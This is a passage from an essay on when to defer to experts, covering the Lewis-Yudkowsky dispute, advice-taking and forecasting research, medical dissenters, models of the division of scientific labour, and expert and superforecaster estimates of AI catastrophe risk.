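In an online discussion of his essay, Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims that Yudkowsky's position requires. The first is that supposed experts do badly enough on a reasonably large number of subjects for a sensible outsider to do better. The second is that the outsider can reliably tell which subjects these are.

Some invented figures show how these claims work together. Suppose an outsider considers 1,000 questions, and the experts have made a mistake he could correct on 50 of them. He suspects a mistake on 80% of those 50, but also on 20% of the other 950, where the experts are right. If he overrules the experts whenever he suspects a mistake, he will be right 40 times and wrong 190 times.

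| Questions on which experts are wrong | False alarms when experts are right | Share of his challenges that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 17% |
| 30% | 20% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 68% |

So Yudkowsky could be right even if few fields are badly mistaken, as long as he rarely suspects a sound one, while Lewis could still be right if many fields are badly mistaken but outsiders are bad at telling which.

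Yudkowsky warns that almost every institution has some bad incentives, so anyone who looks for inadequacy will seem to find it, even where there is none. He gives an example in which, he says, American hospitals were letting some infants die of liver damage because regulations made it hard to obtain Omegaven, a safer form of intravenous nutrition. It would be too cynical to explain this by supposing that parents don't really care about their newborn babies, because some parents drove for hours every month to buy Omegaven from a hospital in Boston.

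Yudkowsky also reports a case in which he wrongly doubted the experts. Physicists had searched 90% of the range in which they might find the Higgs boson, a particle their theories predicted, and he bet $25 that they would never find it. They found it in the remaining 10%. He became more willing to believe physicists about things like dark matter, and stopped making bets of that kind.

He estimates that you should expect to substantially improve on civilization's knowledge no more than twice in your lifetime, and only after years of work. About once a year, you might combine existing but unpopular ideas into something that works better for you than the standard option, as he did with the lights. You can take sides in existing disputes between experts much more often. These limits make his advice seem less immodest than his remarks about Japan suggest.

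### The dispute over track records

If some people can tell which fields are failing, their past judgments should show it. In the discussion of Lewis's essay, a supporter said that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record, and that this was good evidence against modesty. Lewis thought the record supported modesty. He conceded that the rationalist community had had "one big win", on AI, but saw little else. He didn't explain the win, but presumably he meant that the community had taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously long before most researchers did. That is a judgment about which problems matter, and it doesn't show that the community forecasts AI well. Yudkowsky mentions losing a bet to the friend who had questioned him about Japan, because AI systems improved faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky had expected.

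Lewis added that specialists tend to be unimpressed by what rationalists write about their subjects, including free will, animal consciousness and quantum mechanics. He said that the academic decision theorists who knew of Yudkowsky's decision theory ranged from lukewarm to scathing. Another participant said this didn't match his experience of talking to physicists. Yudkowsky's supporters also argued that new ideas can take decades to spread through a field, so a cool reception doesn't show that an idea is wrong. That is true, but specialists also give most bad ideas a cool reception. For many of these questions, nobody expects a decisive answer soon, so they don't help much in judging who has the better record.

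Bets and predictions are more informative. One critic pointed out that Yudkowsky had joked about his amazing ability to lose bets, while the economist Bryan Caplan, who usually sides with the consensus, had won all of his. Shulman credited Yudkowsky with several striking successes but thought he overestimated how often institutions fail and should look harder for good reasons behind what they do. Shulman thought Yudkowsky had done this for quantum mechanics but not for nutrition, where he had endorsed a contrarian theory of obesity that he later considered badly wrong.

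Lewis compares the best contrarians to venture capitalists, because their bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but still usually wrong. He thinks that when one of them attacks a consensus, everyone should become somewhat less confident in it without adopting the contrarian's view. He also warns that some people with impressive records are just lucky. If 1,000 people each made three bold claims, each with a 10% chance of being right, about one person would be right all three times.

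Nobody in this exchange had a complete list, compiled before the outcomes were known, of the times Yudkowsky or other rationalists had disagreed with experts, so each side could pick its own examples. Yudkowsky acknowledges that both of his main examples are cherry-picked, which means they can only illustrate his method. The exchange gives little support to the claim that rationalists can reliably identify failing fields, but it doesn't show that nobody can.

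### Common sense as a starting point

The philosopher Nick Beckstead takes an intermediate position. As Lewis summarises it, you should use something like the common sense of elites as your prior and hesitate to depart from it without good reason. Other people's opinions then determine where you start, but your own evidence can still lead you to a different view.

Suppose well-informed people give a claim a credence of 0.05, and you discover an argument for it that you think is ten times as likely to look this good if the claim is true as if it is false. Your odds go from 1:19 to 10:19, and your credence rises to about 0.34. If you instead counted yourself as one peer among a hundred, even complete certainty would raise the average only to about 0.06. (Lewis would let you go higher if you expected the other 99 to find the argument persuasive once they heard it.)

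This leaves room for individual discovery, but the result depends heavily on your estimate of how good the argument is, and people are partial to their own arguments. If the argument multiplies the odds by three, not ten, your credence should be only 0.14. If the well-informed people already knew the argument when they settled on 0.05, your credence should hardly change. Beckstead's position therefore gives the most freedom to someone who has found something new, who can also apply Lewis's test of showing it to the experts.

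### Before overruling a field

Lewis and Yudkowsky could probably agree on much of what an outsider should do first. He should find out who has studied the exact question, since he may not have heard from them yet. Before criticising the Bank of Japan, for instance, he would look for economists outside it who had written about its policy. If they disagree with each other, he can take a side without claiming to know better than the whole profession. If nobody has studied the question, he can answer it without contradicting anyone, though there will be nobody to catch his mistakes.

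An outsider who thinks the experts' incentives have misled them should work out what else would be true if he were right, and check whether it is, as Yudkowsky did with the story about uncaring parents. He should also ask whether he has incentives of his own, such as an audience that enjoys hearing that the experts are fools.

An outsider who disagrees with a field should show his argument to someone able to find fault with it, and write down beforehand how he expects that person to react. Lewis passes on Pablo Stafforini's suggestion that a contrarian and a skeptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. The skeptic pays the fee if the expert moves significantly toward that case, and otherwise the contrarian pays. This should suit Yudkowsky, who urges his readers to bet money on their beliefs. To be fair to the contrarian, they should choose an expert who has the necessary skills but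 whose career doesn't depend on the consensus, perhaps someone from a neighbouring field.

When a trial is safe and cheap, as it was with the light bulbs, he can run it without first settling who is right. He should also keep a list of every field he has examined, including those he decided to trust, and record his credence and the eventual outcome for each. If the list includes a dozen whole fields he judged badly mistaken, he should suspect his own judgment first, by Yudkowsky's standards as well as Lewis's.

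## What does the record show about crowds, experts and dissenters?

Hardly anyone keeps a list of outsiders who overruled a field, so nobody can look up how often they turn out to be right. Researchers have better records of how far people revise their answers when someone gives them a different one, and of how accurate the predictions of experts and groups have been.

### Do people listen too little?

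Psychologists usually study this by asking you to estimate a quantity, showing you another person's estimate, and letting you revise yours. They then calculate how far you moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means you ignored the advice, and 1 means you adopted it. If the adviser is as accurate as you are and your errors are unrelated to theirs, the best weight is 0.5, which fits the equal weight view.

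In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. He then showed them answers from other students, chosen at random, and paid a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. In his sample question, someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and an adviser says 1830. The average of the two, 1867.5, is close to the correct date of 1869. But the students gave advice an average weight of only 0.27, which would move the guess to 1885. Twenty-eight of them favoured their own answers, although the advisers were slightly more accurate. Even this limited use of advice reduced the average error from 56 years to 45.

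Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found that people discount advice, and that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Yaniv thinks people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. That would explain why the students who knew more history gave advice less weight (0.20) than the others did (0.33).

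Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. It rose to 0.48 when the experimenters' description of the adviser suggested good advice, and fell to 0.32 when it suggested bad advice. The true average may be lower, because studies finding little advice-taking appear to have gone unpublished, and the usual measure treats people who move away from the advice as if they had stayed where they were.

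An average weight of 0.39 on advice would do little harm if people moved 39% of the way toward the adviser's estimate every time. For two equally accurate people with unrelated errors, moving a fraction w of the way leaves (1 − w)² + w² of the original squared error, which is 50% for moving halfway and 52% for moving 39% of the way. But Soll and Larrick (2009) found that people tend to choose one of the two estimates instead of compromising. According to *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015), participants in those experiments chose one estimate in close to half of the cases and averaged in about a fifth. Someone who keeps her own answer 61% of the time and adopts the adviser's the other 39% also has an average weight of 0.39, but she gains nothing unless she can tell which answer is better. Soll and Larrick concluded that most of their participants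 would have been more accurate if they had always averaged.

Choosing one person's estimate is better than averaging two when one person is much more accurate and you know which one. According to Bednarik and Schultze's formulas, if neither person is biased and their errors are unrelated, averaging is more accurate than using the better person's estimate as long as the worse person's average squared error is less than three times the better person's.

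*Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, by Larrick and Soll, found that many people expect the average of two estimates to be only as accurate as a typical one. That is true when both estimates err in the same direction, but when they fall on opposite sides of the truth, as with the Suez Canal, the errors partly cancel.

But this misunderstanding can't be the whole explanation, because people average more readily when neither estimate is theirs. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* (2011), Soll and Mannes gave participants the same feedback about past accuracy in both situations. Participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates but averaged when combining other people's. This supports Lewis's suggestion to imagine what an outside observer would make of your disagreement.

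Telling people how accurate their advisers are doesn't solve the problem either. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven computer programs. In the first experiment, participants had to learn each program's accuracy from feedback. They gave advice an average weight of 0.36, and their accuracy rose from 42% to 51%. With the most accurate program, it rose by 16 percentage points but remained 6 points below the program's own. They would have done better to copy that program, and they had noticed that it was more accurate than they were. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants beforehand how accurate they and each program were, but they made the same mistakes. Participants also trusted programs that expressed more confidence,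 even when those programs were no more accurate.

More advisers don't seem to help as much as they should. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If eight advisers are each as accurate as you and everyone's errors are unrelated, your own estimate should get only a ninth of the weight.

These experiments are good evidence that people underrate an honest, equally informed stranger. Outside the laboratory, the stranger may be lying or repeating something you have already heard. A thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, suggests that people may bring reasonable caution from ordinary life into experiments where it makes them less accurate. The experiments mostly concern single estimates, so they can't show how much a person should defer to a whole profession, which depends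 on how accurate the profession is.

### Twenty years of political predictions

Between the mid-1980s and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. They made more than 80,000 forecasts. Many questions had three possible answers. For example, a country's economic growth could speed up, slow down or stay about the same.

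In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock compared these experts' forecasts with a baseline that assigned a one-third probability to each of three possible outcomes. On average, the experts did little better than the baseline, and by some measures they did worse. Events they had called impossible happened about 15% of the time. They clearly beat undergraduates who had read only short briefings, so knowing something did help. But specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than experts from other fields, and simple statistical rules that projected recent trends forward beat them all.

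This is less encouraging for outsiders than it seems, because Tetlock's outsiders were well-informed professionals and they only matched the specialists. Someone who no longer trusts the specialists would do better to use the statistical rule than their own judgment. Tetlock asked the experts about uncertain futures, so the results don't show that they know little about politics. A historian of Russia knows a great deal about Russia that no such question would test.

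Some experts were consistently more accurate than others. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. Experts whom journalists consulted more often tended to be less accurate, so a novice who picks the most quotable expert may be picking one of the least accurate.

### When experience makes people accurate

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in expert judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were remarkably good. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experts develop reliable intuitions under two conditions. The environment has to be regular enough that the cues people notice reliably predict what will happen, and people have to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

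Chess players meet both conditions, and so do weather forecasters, who learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right. Kahneman later contrasted anaesthetists, who usually see the effects of their actions within minutes, with radiologists, who seldom learn which abnormalities they missed. People who pick shares get plenty of feedback, but prices are too irregular for them to learn much from it. Political experts making long-range predictions meet neither condition. They wait years to learn whether a government fell, and if they were wrong, they can usually explain why they were nearly right.

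You can't tell which situation you are in from how confident you feel. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who have never had a chance to learn a skill can feel as sure of their intuitions as people who have.

The same person can be expert at one part of a job and not at another. A therapist may be very good at predicting how a patient will react to the next remark, because she finds out immediately. She has much less chance to learn to predict how well patients will be doing in ten years. Someone deciding whether to defer to her on a question should ask how often she has found out the answers to similar questions, which may have little to do with how long she has practised.

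### Forecasters who kept score

Political forecasts improve when forecasters receive feedback. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether a particular leader would lose power before a given date. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some about an hour's training in thinking about probabilities. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the training improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and that teams were about 23% more accurate than individuals.

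Each year, the project put the most accurate 2% of its volunteers in teams together and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top group the following year, whereas most would have dropped out if they had merely been lucky. As a group, superforecasters were more accurate when predicting 300 days ahead than ordinary volunteers were at 100 days.

The project also gave more weight to people with better records and then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%. For example, it might raise an average of 70% to 85%. Upco gives a similar result for two people who each say 0.7, and both methods make sense when forecasters have separate evidence.

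When the volunteers and intelligence analysts with access to secret information both traded in prediction markets, they were about equally accurate. The popular claim that the volunteers beat the analysts by 30% compares the project's best formula for combining the volunteers' forecasts with an internal prediction market in which few analysts took part. *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts* (Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, 2022) found that this difference in method explained part of the gap. Matching the analysts is still impressive for amateurs reading the news, but it doesn't show that they knew better than the professionals.

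Most people who want advice can't run a tournament, but they may be able to find a few good judges. In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed ranking people by some sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent questions, and averaging the estimates of the top five. They tested this on 90 existing data sets and in simulations. The small group did well in nearly all settings, while averaging everyone and following the single best person each did badly in some.

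For example, suppose 25 people estimate a quantity. Five have a typical error of 10, the other twenty have a typical error of 30, and their errors are unrelated.

| Whose estimates you use | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One of the five best | 10 |
| All 25, averaged | 5.4 |
| The five best, averaged | 4.5 |
| Three of the best and two others, averaged | 9.2 |

The small group's advantage disappears if you misidentify two of its five members. Without a good record to rank people by, averaging everyone is safer.

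### Two dissenters in medicine

A lone dissenter is sometimes right, but an average gives that person's opinion little weight, and people tend to discount it too. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people who see a few opinions once and receive no feedback discount an extreme one.

In 1982 Barry Marshall, a trainee physician in Perth, and Robin Warren, a pathologist, studied stomach tissue from 100 patients and found curved bacteria in 58 of them, including almost everyone with an ulcer. Doctors generally blamed ulcers on stomach acid and stress, and many thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there. The results Marshall and Warren published in 1984 showed only that the bacteria and ulcers occurred together. Marshall then drank a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach, though not an ulcer.

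More persuasive evidence came from treating patients. In a trial that Marshall and his colleagues published in 1988, ulcers returned within a year in 84% of patients whose bacteria persisted after the ulcer healed, but in only 21% of those whose bacteria were gone. In 1994 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers, and in 2005 Marshall and Warren won the Nobel Prize. Kimball Atwood argued in *Bacteria, Ulcers, and Ostracism?* (2004) that researchers took up the idea quickly and accepted it about as fast as the evidence allowed, although people often tell the story as one of a profession that refused to listen. A doctor who doubted the idea in 1984 and believed it ten years later may have judged the evidence correctly both times.

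Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, argued in 1987 that HIV was harmless. He later blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and on AZT, a treatment for the disease. He was a member of the US National Academy of Sciences and an authority on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. His credentials were much better than Marshall's, so someone choosing between the two dissenters by reputation would have chosen Duesberg.

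But if HIV were harmless, infected people should have died no faster than similar people without it. Sarah Darby and her colleagues tested this in a 1995 study of British men with haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated blood products. Before the epidemic, about 8 in every 1,000 men with severe haemophilia died each year. That rate stayed at 8 among those who never caught HIV, but had reached 81 by 1991–92 among those who did. Both groups had the same disease and had mostly received similar treatment for it, so haemophilia couldn't explain the difference. Duesberg didn't change his mind, even after combinations of drugs that suppress the virus sharply reduced deaths from AIDS.

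Both men complained that their colleagues were ignoring them, so the complaint didn't show who was right. Checks by other people were more useful. Other laboratories soon found Marshall and Warren's bacteria, and removing the bacteria prevented ulcers from returning, while Duesberg's theory made predictions that failed.

### Why a list of heroes gives no success rate

Many other dissenters have been vindicated. Alfred Wegener, for example, proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. But a list of such people can't show how often dissenters are right, because it leaves out those who were wrong, and hardly anyone records them. Suppose the list has 50 names. If 100 people challenged a consensus in the same period, half of them were right, but if 50,000 did, only one in a thousand was. The list would be the same in both cases. A skeptic's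 list of cranks is also misleading, because it leaves out the dissenters who were right.

It can also be unclear what counts as success. Wegener was right that continents move, but the forces he suggested were far too weak to move them. Geologists were right to reject his mechanism, but wrong if they concluded that the continents had stayed put.

A few studies have sampled medical knowledge without choosing cases by how they turned out. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Thierry Poynard and colleagues (2002) took 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from articles published between 1945 and 1999. They judged that 60% were still true in 2000, 19% were obsolete and 21% were false. In *A Decade of Reversal*, Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) went through ten years of the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 articles that tested an established medical practice. In 146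 (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

Neither figure measures how often medical consensus is wrong. Poynard's team sampled conclusions from individual articles, and many specialists may never have accepted them. The team also judged those conclusions by medical opinion in 2000, which may be mistaken. Researchers are probably more likely to test a practice they already doubt, so the 40% is likely too high for established practices in general.

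These studies also don't show how often dissenters are right, because a field can be wrong without any particular critic being right. Suppose a field is wrong on 21% of questions, each question has four critics with incompatible answers, and one of the four is right whenever the field is wrong. A critic chosen at random would then be right about 5% of the time.

To measure directly how often dissenters are right, researchers could take a random sample of claims that most specialists accepted in, say, 1990, and search the publications of that time for everyone who rejected them. They would record each dissenter's alternative, evidence and qualifications. Specialists who didn't know who had held which view could then judge the claims against later evidence, with a separate category for questions that remain open. The results would also show whether credentials, new data or earlier successes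 help to identify the dissenters who are right. No study of this kind seems to exist, so anyone who says that dissenters are usually wrong, or right more often than people think, is relying on examples and general arguments.

### When nobody will know the answer for decades

Some of this evidence concerns questions very different from a decade-long forecast. Averaging still helps in principle, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on anyone learning the answer. But if nobody has seen anything like the event, forecasters may all reason from the same few historical comparisons and err in the same direction, like Condorcet's judges when they share misleading evidence.

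Track records are also less useful for judging longer-range forecasts. Tetlock's experts were most likely to beat chance on questions about the next year, and their accuracy fell close to chance on questions three to five years ahead. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on questions that resolved within about a year. Some of their habits, such as starting from how often similar things have happened, may help with longer forecasts. But someone who predicts elections well six months ahead hasn't shown that she can predict a new technology's effects in 2060.

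The best evidence on long-range forecasting concerns things that change slowly. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts of up to 25 years that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage. So specialists can sometimes make better long-range forecasts than generalists, and their short-range forecasts give some indication of the subjects on which they will do so.

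In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters forecast whether humanity will survive this century. There are no past outcomes for scoring anyone on such a question, but people can still look for nearer events that the competing views predict differently. Doctors who disagreed about ulcers in 1984 could give patients antibiotics and count how many were ill again a year later, without waiting for one general theory of the stomach to prevail.

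## Does inquiry go better when some people refuse to defer?

A doctor who fully accepted her profession's view of ulcers in 1984 would have had little reason to try antibiotics. A field may therefore benefit if a few of its members keep working on an idea that the rest reject, though this doesn't make the idea any likelier to be true. What one person should believe depends on her evidence, including other people's opinions. But the mix of beliefs and projects that gives a whole community the best chance of finding the truth can include beliefs that some members' evidence doesn't support.

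Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines an episode in the history of chemistry. Until noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence gives the old phlogiston theory a probability of 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49. Lavoisier then does an experiment that reverses the two figures. If chemists always work on the more probable theory, they all drop phlogiston as soon as they hear the result. Each of them has judged the evidence correctly, but a ruler who wanted his chemists to find the truth would not have assigned them all to a theory with a probability of 0.51.

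### Ten chemists and two methods

Kitcher works this out for chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can build models and guess, and everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. In one version, n people using a method have a chance of success of

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the most the method could achieve with unlimited staff, and k measures how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are ten chemists, k is 0.3, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. The first chemist on X-rays then adds 16 percentage points to the chance of success, while the tenth adds only 1. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work, so one can add their chances together.

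| On X-rays | On models | Chance that someone succeeds | Prize chance for each X-ray worker | Prize chance for each model-builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% | 5.7% | – |
| 9 | 1 | 64% | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 7 | 3 | 70% | 7.5% | 5.9% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% | 8.3% | 5.2% |

The best split is six people on one method and four on the other. Having one person build models would help slightly even if that method's chance of success could never exceed 5%.

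All ten chemists can agree on every figure. The four who build models correctly think X-rays are more likely to work. So the example supports having a variety of projects, but it gives nobody a reason to become more confident in the method they are using.

Kitcher suggests that ambition might lead some chemists to volunteer to build models. The last two columns are based on the assumptions that whoever finds the structure wins a prize and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. When all ten are on X-rays, a chemist can improve her chance of the prize from 5.7% to 7.8% by leaving to build models alone. A second chemist also gains by leaving, but a third would lower her chance from 6.8% to 5.9%, so eight stay on X-rays and two build models. The group is therefore more likely to find the structure if its members each want the prize than if they all insist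 on using the best method.

Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the system scientists use to give credit is especially good at spreading effort among research programmes in a way that benefits society. The first person to make a discovery gets the reward, and everyone else working on it gets none, however close they were.

The mechanism can easily fail, though. Suppose both methods might work, their chances of success are independent, and if both succeed, each is equally likely to succeed first. The best split is then seven and three. But a chemist who left to build models alone would now have a 5.6% chance of the prize, slightly less than the 5.7% she has on X-rays, so everyone stays on X-rays.

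A method may also need several people before it has much chance of success. Another of Kitcher's versions allows figures on which four people give a method its full chance of success, while one person gives it only 16% of that. A lone model-builder would then have a 4.7% chance of the prize, compared with 6% if she stayed with X-rays, so everyone stays with X-rays and the group has a 60% chance of success. If the head of a laboratory moves two people to model-building together, each has a 7.5% chance of the prize. A third person then has reason to join them, and the group's chance of success rises to 85%. Kitcher concludes that a little autocracy in laboratories can be useful.

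Kitcher's and Strevens's models assume that scientists know how their colleagues are divided among projects and how likely each project is to succeed. Michael Weisberg reports on his project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that he and Ryan Muldoon found the models behave quite differently when these two key assumptions are slightly weakened. Felipe Romero raises another objection in *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017). If only the first discoverer gets credit, scientists have little reason to repeat one another's experiments, and some prize-winning discoveries will be false.

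### Can irrational people make a rational group?

*The Independence Thesis*, by Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, argues that rational individuals can form an irrational group and irrational individuals can form a rational one, so rules for a good scientist and rules for a good scientific community don't follow from each other. The ten chemists who all choose X-rays are an example of rational individuals forming an irrational group.

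The second half would be more useful to people who refuse to defer, since they could admit to being unreasonable and still claim to be helping. *The Independence Thesis in Practice* (Rich and Liu, 2024) urges scepticism about real examples of it. The paper reinterprets information cascades, such as the one among judges who speak in turn, as a problem of cooperation. A judge might announce her own reading of a case after several others have said the opposite. Her verdict is less likely to be correct than if she had followed them, but later judges learn something from it. If she cares whether the group gets the case right, she has not acted irrationally. She also needn't believe the verdict she announces, as long as the others know that she is reporting only her own reading.

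### Doctors who share their results

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is, but doctors comparing two treatments have to find out, and they learn about a treatment only if somebody uses it. In 2007 Kevin Zollman simulated this situation in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, adapting a model by two economists.

Every doctor in the simulation knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. Each doctor starts with a random credence that B is the better treatment. In each round, she gives 1,000 patients whichever treatment she thinks is better, then updates her credence by Bayes' rule on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. The simulation stops when everyone uses A or everyone is almost certain that B is better. If everyone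 uses A, they can never discover their mistake, because nobody is producing evidence about B any more.

A little bad luck can make a group of doctors abandon treatment B even when it is the better one. About a quarter of the time, 1,000 patients on B will include 490 successes or fewer. Seeing a result of 490 lowers a doctor's credence that B is better from 0.51 to 0.49, so that doctor will switch to A. If every doctor sees every result, one unlucky batch can make several of them switch at once. If they are arranged in a ring and each sees only two neighbours' results, doctors farther away will keep using B, perhaps for long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that the ring settled on the better treatment more often than the fully connected group, but took longer.

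In a 2010 version, he found that stubbornness could have the same benefit, because doctors who start with very firm opinions don't all abandon a treatment after a few bad results. But disagreement helped only if it eventually ended, and doctors who were stubborn and also saw few of their colleagues' results were often still divided after 10,000 rounds.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's 2007 model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times for each. Zollman had made the two treatments almost identical. With ten doctors, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when B worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when B worked 52.5% of the time. Larger groups also gained less from the ring. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs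 and the ring in all of them, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

The ring had a bigger advantage when each doctor treated fewer patients per round. So sharing less was useful only when there were few researchers, little data and options that barely differed. As Rosenstock and colleagues point out, it would be odd to respond to a shortage of evidence by sharing less of it. They prefer to have some people keep testing both options, or to require more data before anyone gives up on a theory. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents sometimes tried the option they thought was worse. When they did this often enough, fully connected groups did better than rings.

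Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that variety matters for hard problems and has little value for easy ones. He cites several experiments in which groups searching for good solutions to a problem sometimes did better when members could see less of one another's work. These results give the models some support, but laboratory puzzles are very different from research fields. Zollman's own historical example was the bacterial theory of ulcers. He thought researchers had dropped it too quickly after an influential 1954 study, but others have disputed this account.

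Modellers have since found that groups can also preserve variety if their members ignore some of their colleagues or favour evidence for what they already think. Zollman warns that such methods delay agreement and that some are particularly likely to split a community into hostile camps. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) consider some of the proposed methods impractical or unethical, and think it more promising for funders to coordinate who works on what. A funder can pay someone to test an unpopular theory without anyone having to misjudge the evidence or miss a colleague's results.

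### Working on a theory you don't believe

Zollman's doctors always use the treatment they think is better, so B stays in use only if some of them think highly enough of it. Real researchers can test a theory they consider unlikely. Kitcher discusses the suggestion that scientists should all believe the better-supported theory while some of them pursue the other. He sees a difficulty for scientists who only want true beliefs, because developing a theory that is probably false will probably lead them to more falsehoods. They have a reason to do it only if they also care about what the community finds out. In the example with ten chemists, the tenth to choose a method would add 3.2 percentage points to the group's chance of success as the fourth model-builder, but only 2.6 as the seventh X-ray worker.

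It is harder to see how this works in philosophy, where there is usually no experiment to run and pursuing a view mostly means arguing for it. If conciliationism is correct, philosophers shouldn't believe most of their controversial views. A philosopher who believes hers anyway is irrational, and one who argues for a view she doesn't believe seems insincere. In *Philosophy Without Belief* (2019), Zach Barnett proposes that she set aside the fact that others disagree while working on the question, and defend whatever view her reasoning then supports. She can do this sincerely because she is defending her impression of the arguments, not her all-things-considered credence.

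Alexandra Plakias goes further in *Publishing Without Belief* (2019), arguing that publishing philosophy you don't believe isn't intrinsically wrong, and that nobody has shown it does enough harm to justify a ban. Readers can usually check a philosophical argument without trusting the author. They can't do that with a laboratory measurement, so Will Fleisher thinks that reporting evidence requires belief but advocating a theory doesn't.

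One objection is that readers will be misled. Suppose a historian publishes a forceful case that Truman wanted to intimidate the Soviet Union, although her credence in that claim is only 0.2. Another historian can assess the documents she cites, but a layperson who counts the experts on each side will put her on the wrong one. If the practice is common, published work will be a poor guide to what historians think. She could easily prevent this by saying that she thinks the case deserves a hearing but is probably wrong. But journal editors and readers might then take her less seriously, which would tempt her not to say so.

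The other objection is that a person may not work as hard, or for as long, on a theory she expects to fail. Alexander du Toit kept developing Wegener's unpopular theory in the 1920s and 1930s, and it is hard to imagine him doing so just to improve the distribution of effort among geologists. Kitcher accepts that perseverance, personal investment and even national loyalty may keep people on neglected projects. These motives are useful to the community, but they are not evidence for the theory.

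Prizes and salaries can replace some of that conviction, and so can finding an argument convincing on its own. People may also come to believe a theory because they have spent ten years defending it. A researcher who takes on an unlikely theory could write down her credence in it at the start. If it has risen a great deal by the end, she could ask a colleague who never worked on the theory whether the new evidence accounts for the change.

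## Whom should we believe about catastrophic risk from AI?

Some people who study AI think there is a serious chance that it will kill almost everyone this century, and others put the chance close to zero. Nobody can test these views as quickly as doctors tested the bacterial theory of ulcers. An outsider therefore has to rely heavily on other people's judgment, but AI specialists and superforecasters disagree, and there are good reasons to consult both.

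### The 2022 tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two groups together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or threats to humanity in general. (Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, swaps the two numbers, evidently by mistake, since her table lists answers from 88 superforecasters.) Participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams, and the organisers offered prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

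These were the median forecasts for AI by 2100:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI reduces the human population below 5,000 | 3% | 0.38% |

About 30 AI experts answered these questions. The second asked about extinction as the tournament defined it, and the experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

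The same gap appears outside AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Participants who gave high figures for one danger also tended to give high figures for the others. So part of the disagreement probably comes from a general difference between people who study a danger and people who don't. The specialists may know more, or people who already fear a danger may be more likely to study it, just as believers may be more likely to study the philosophy of religion.

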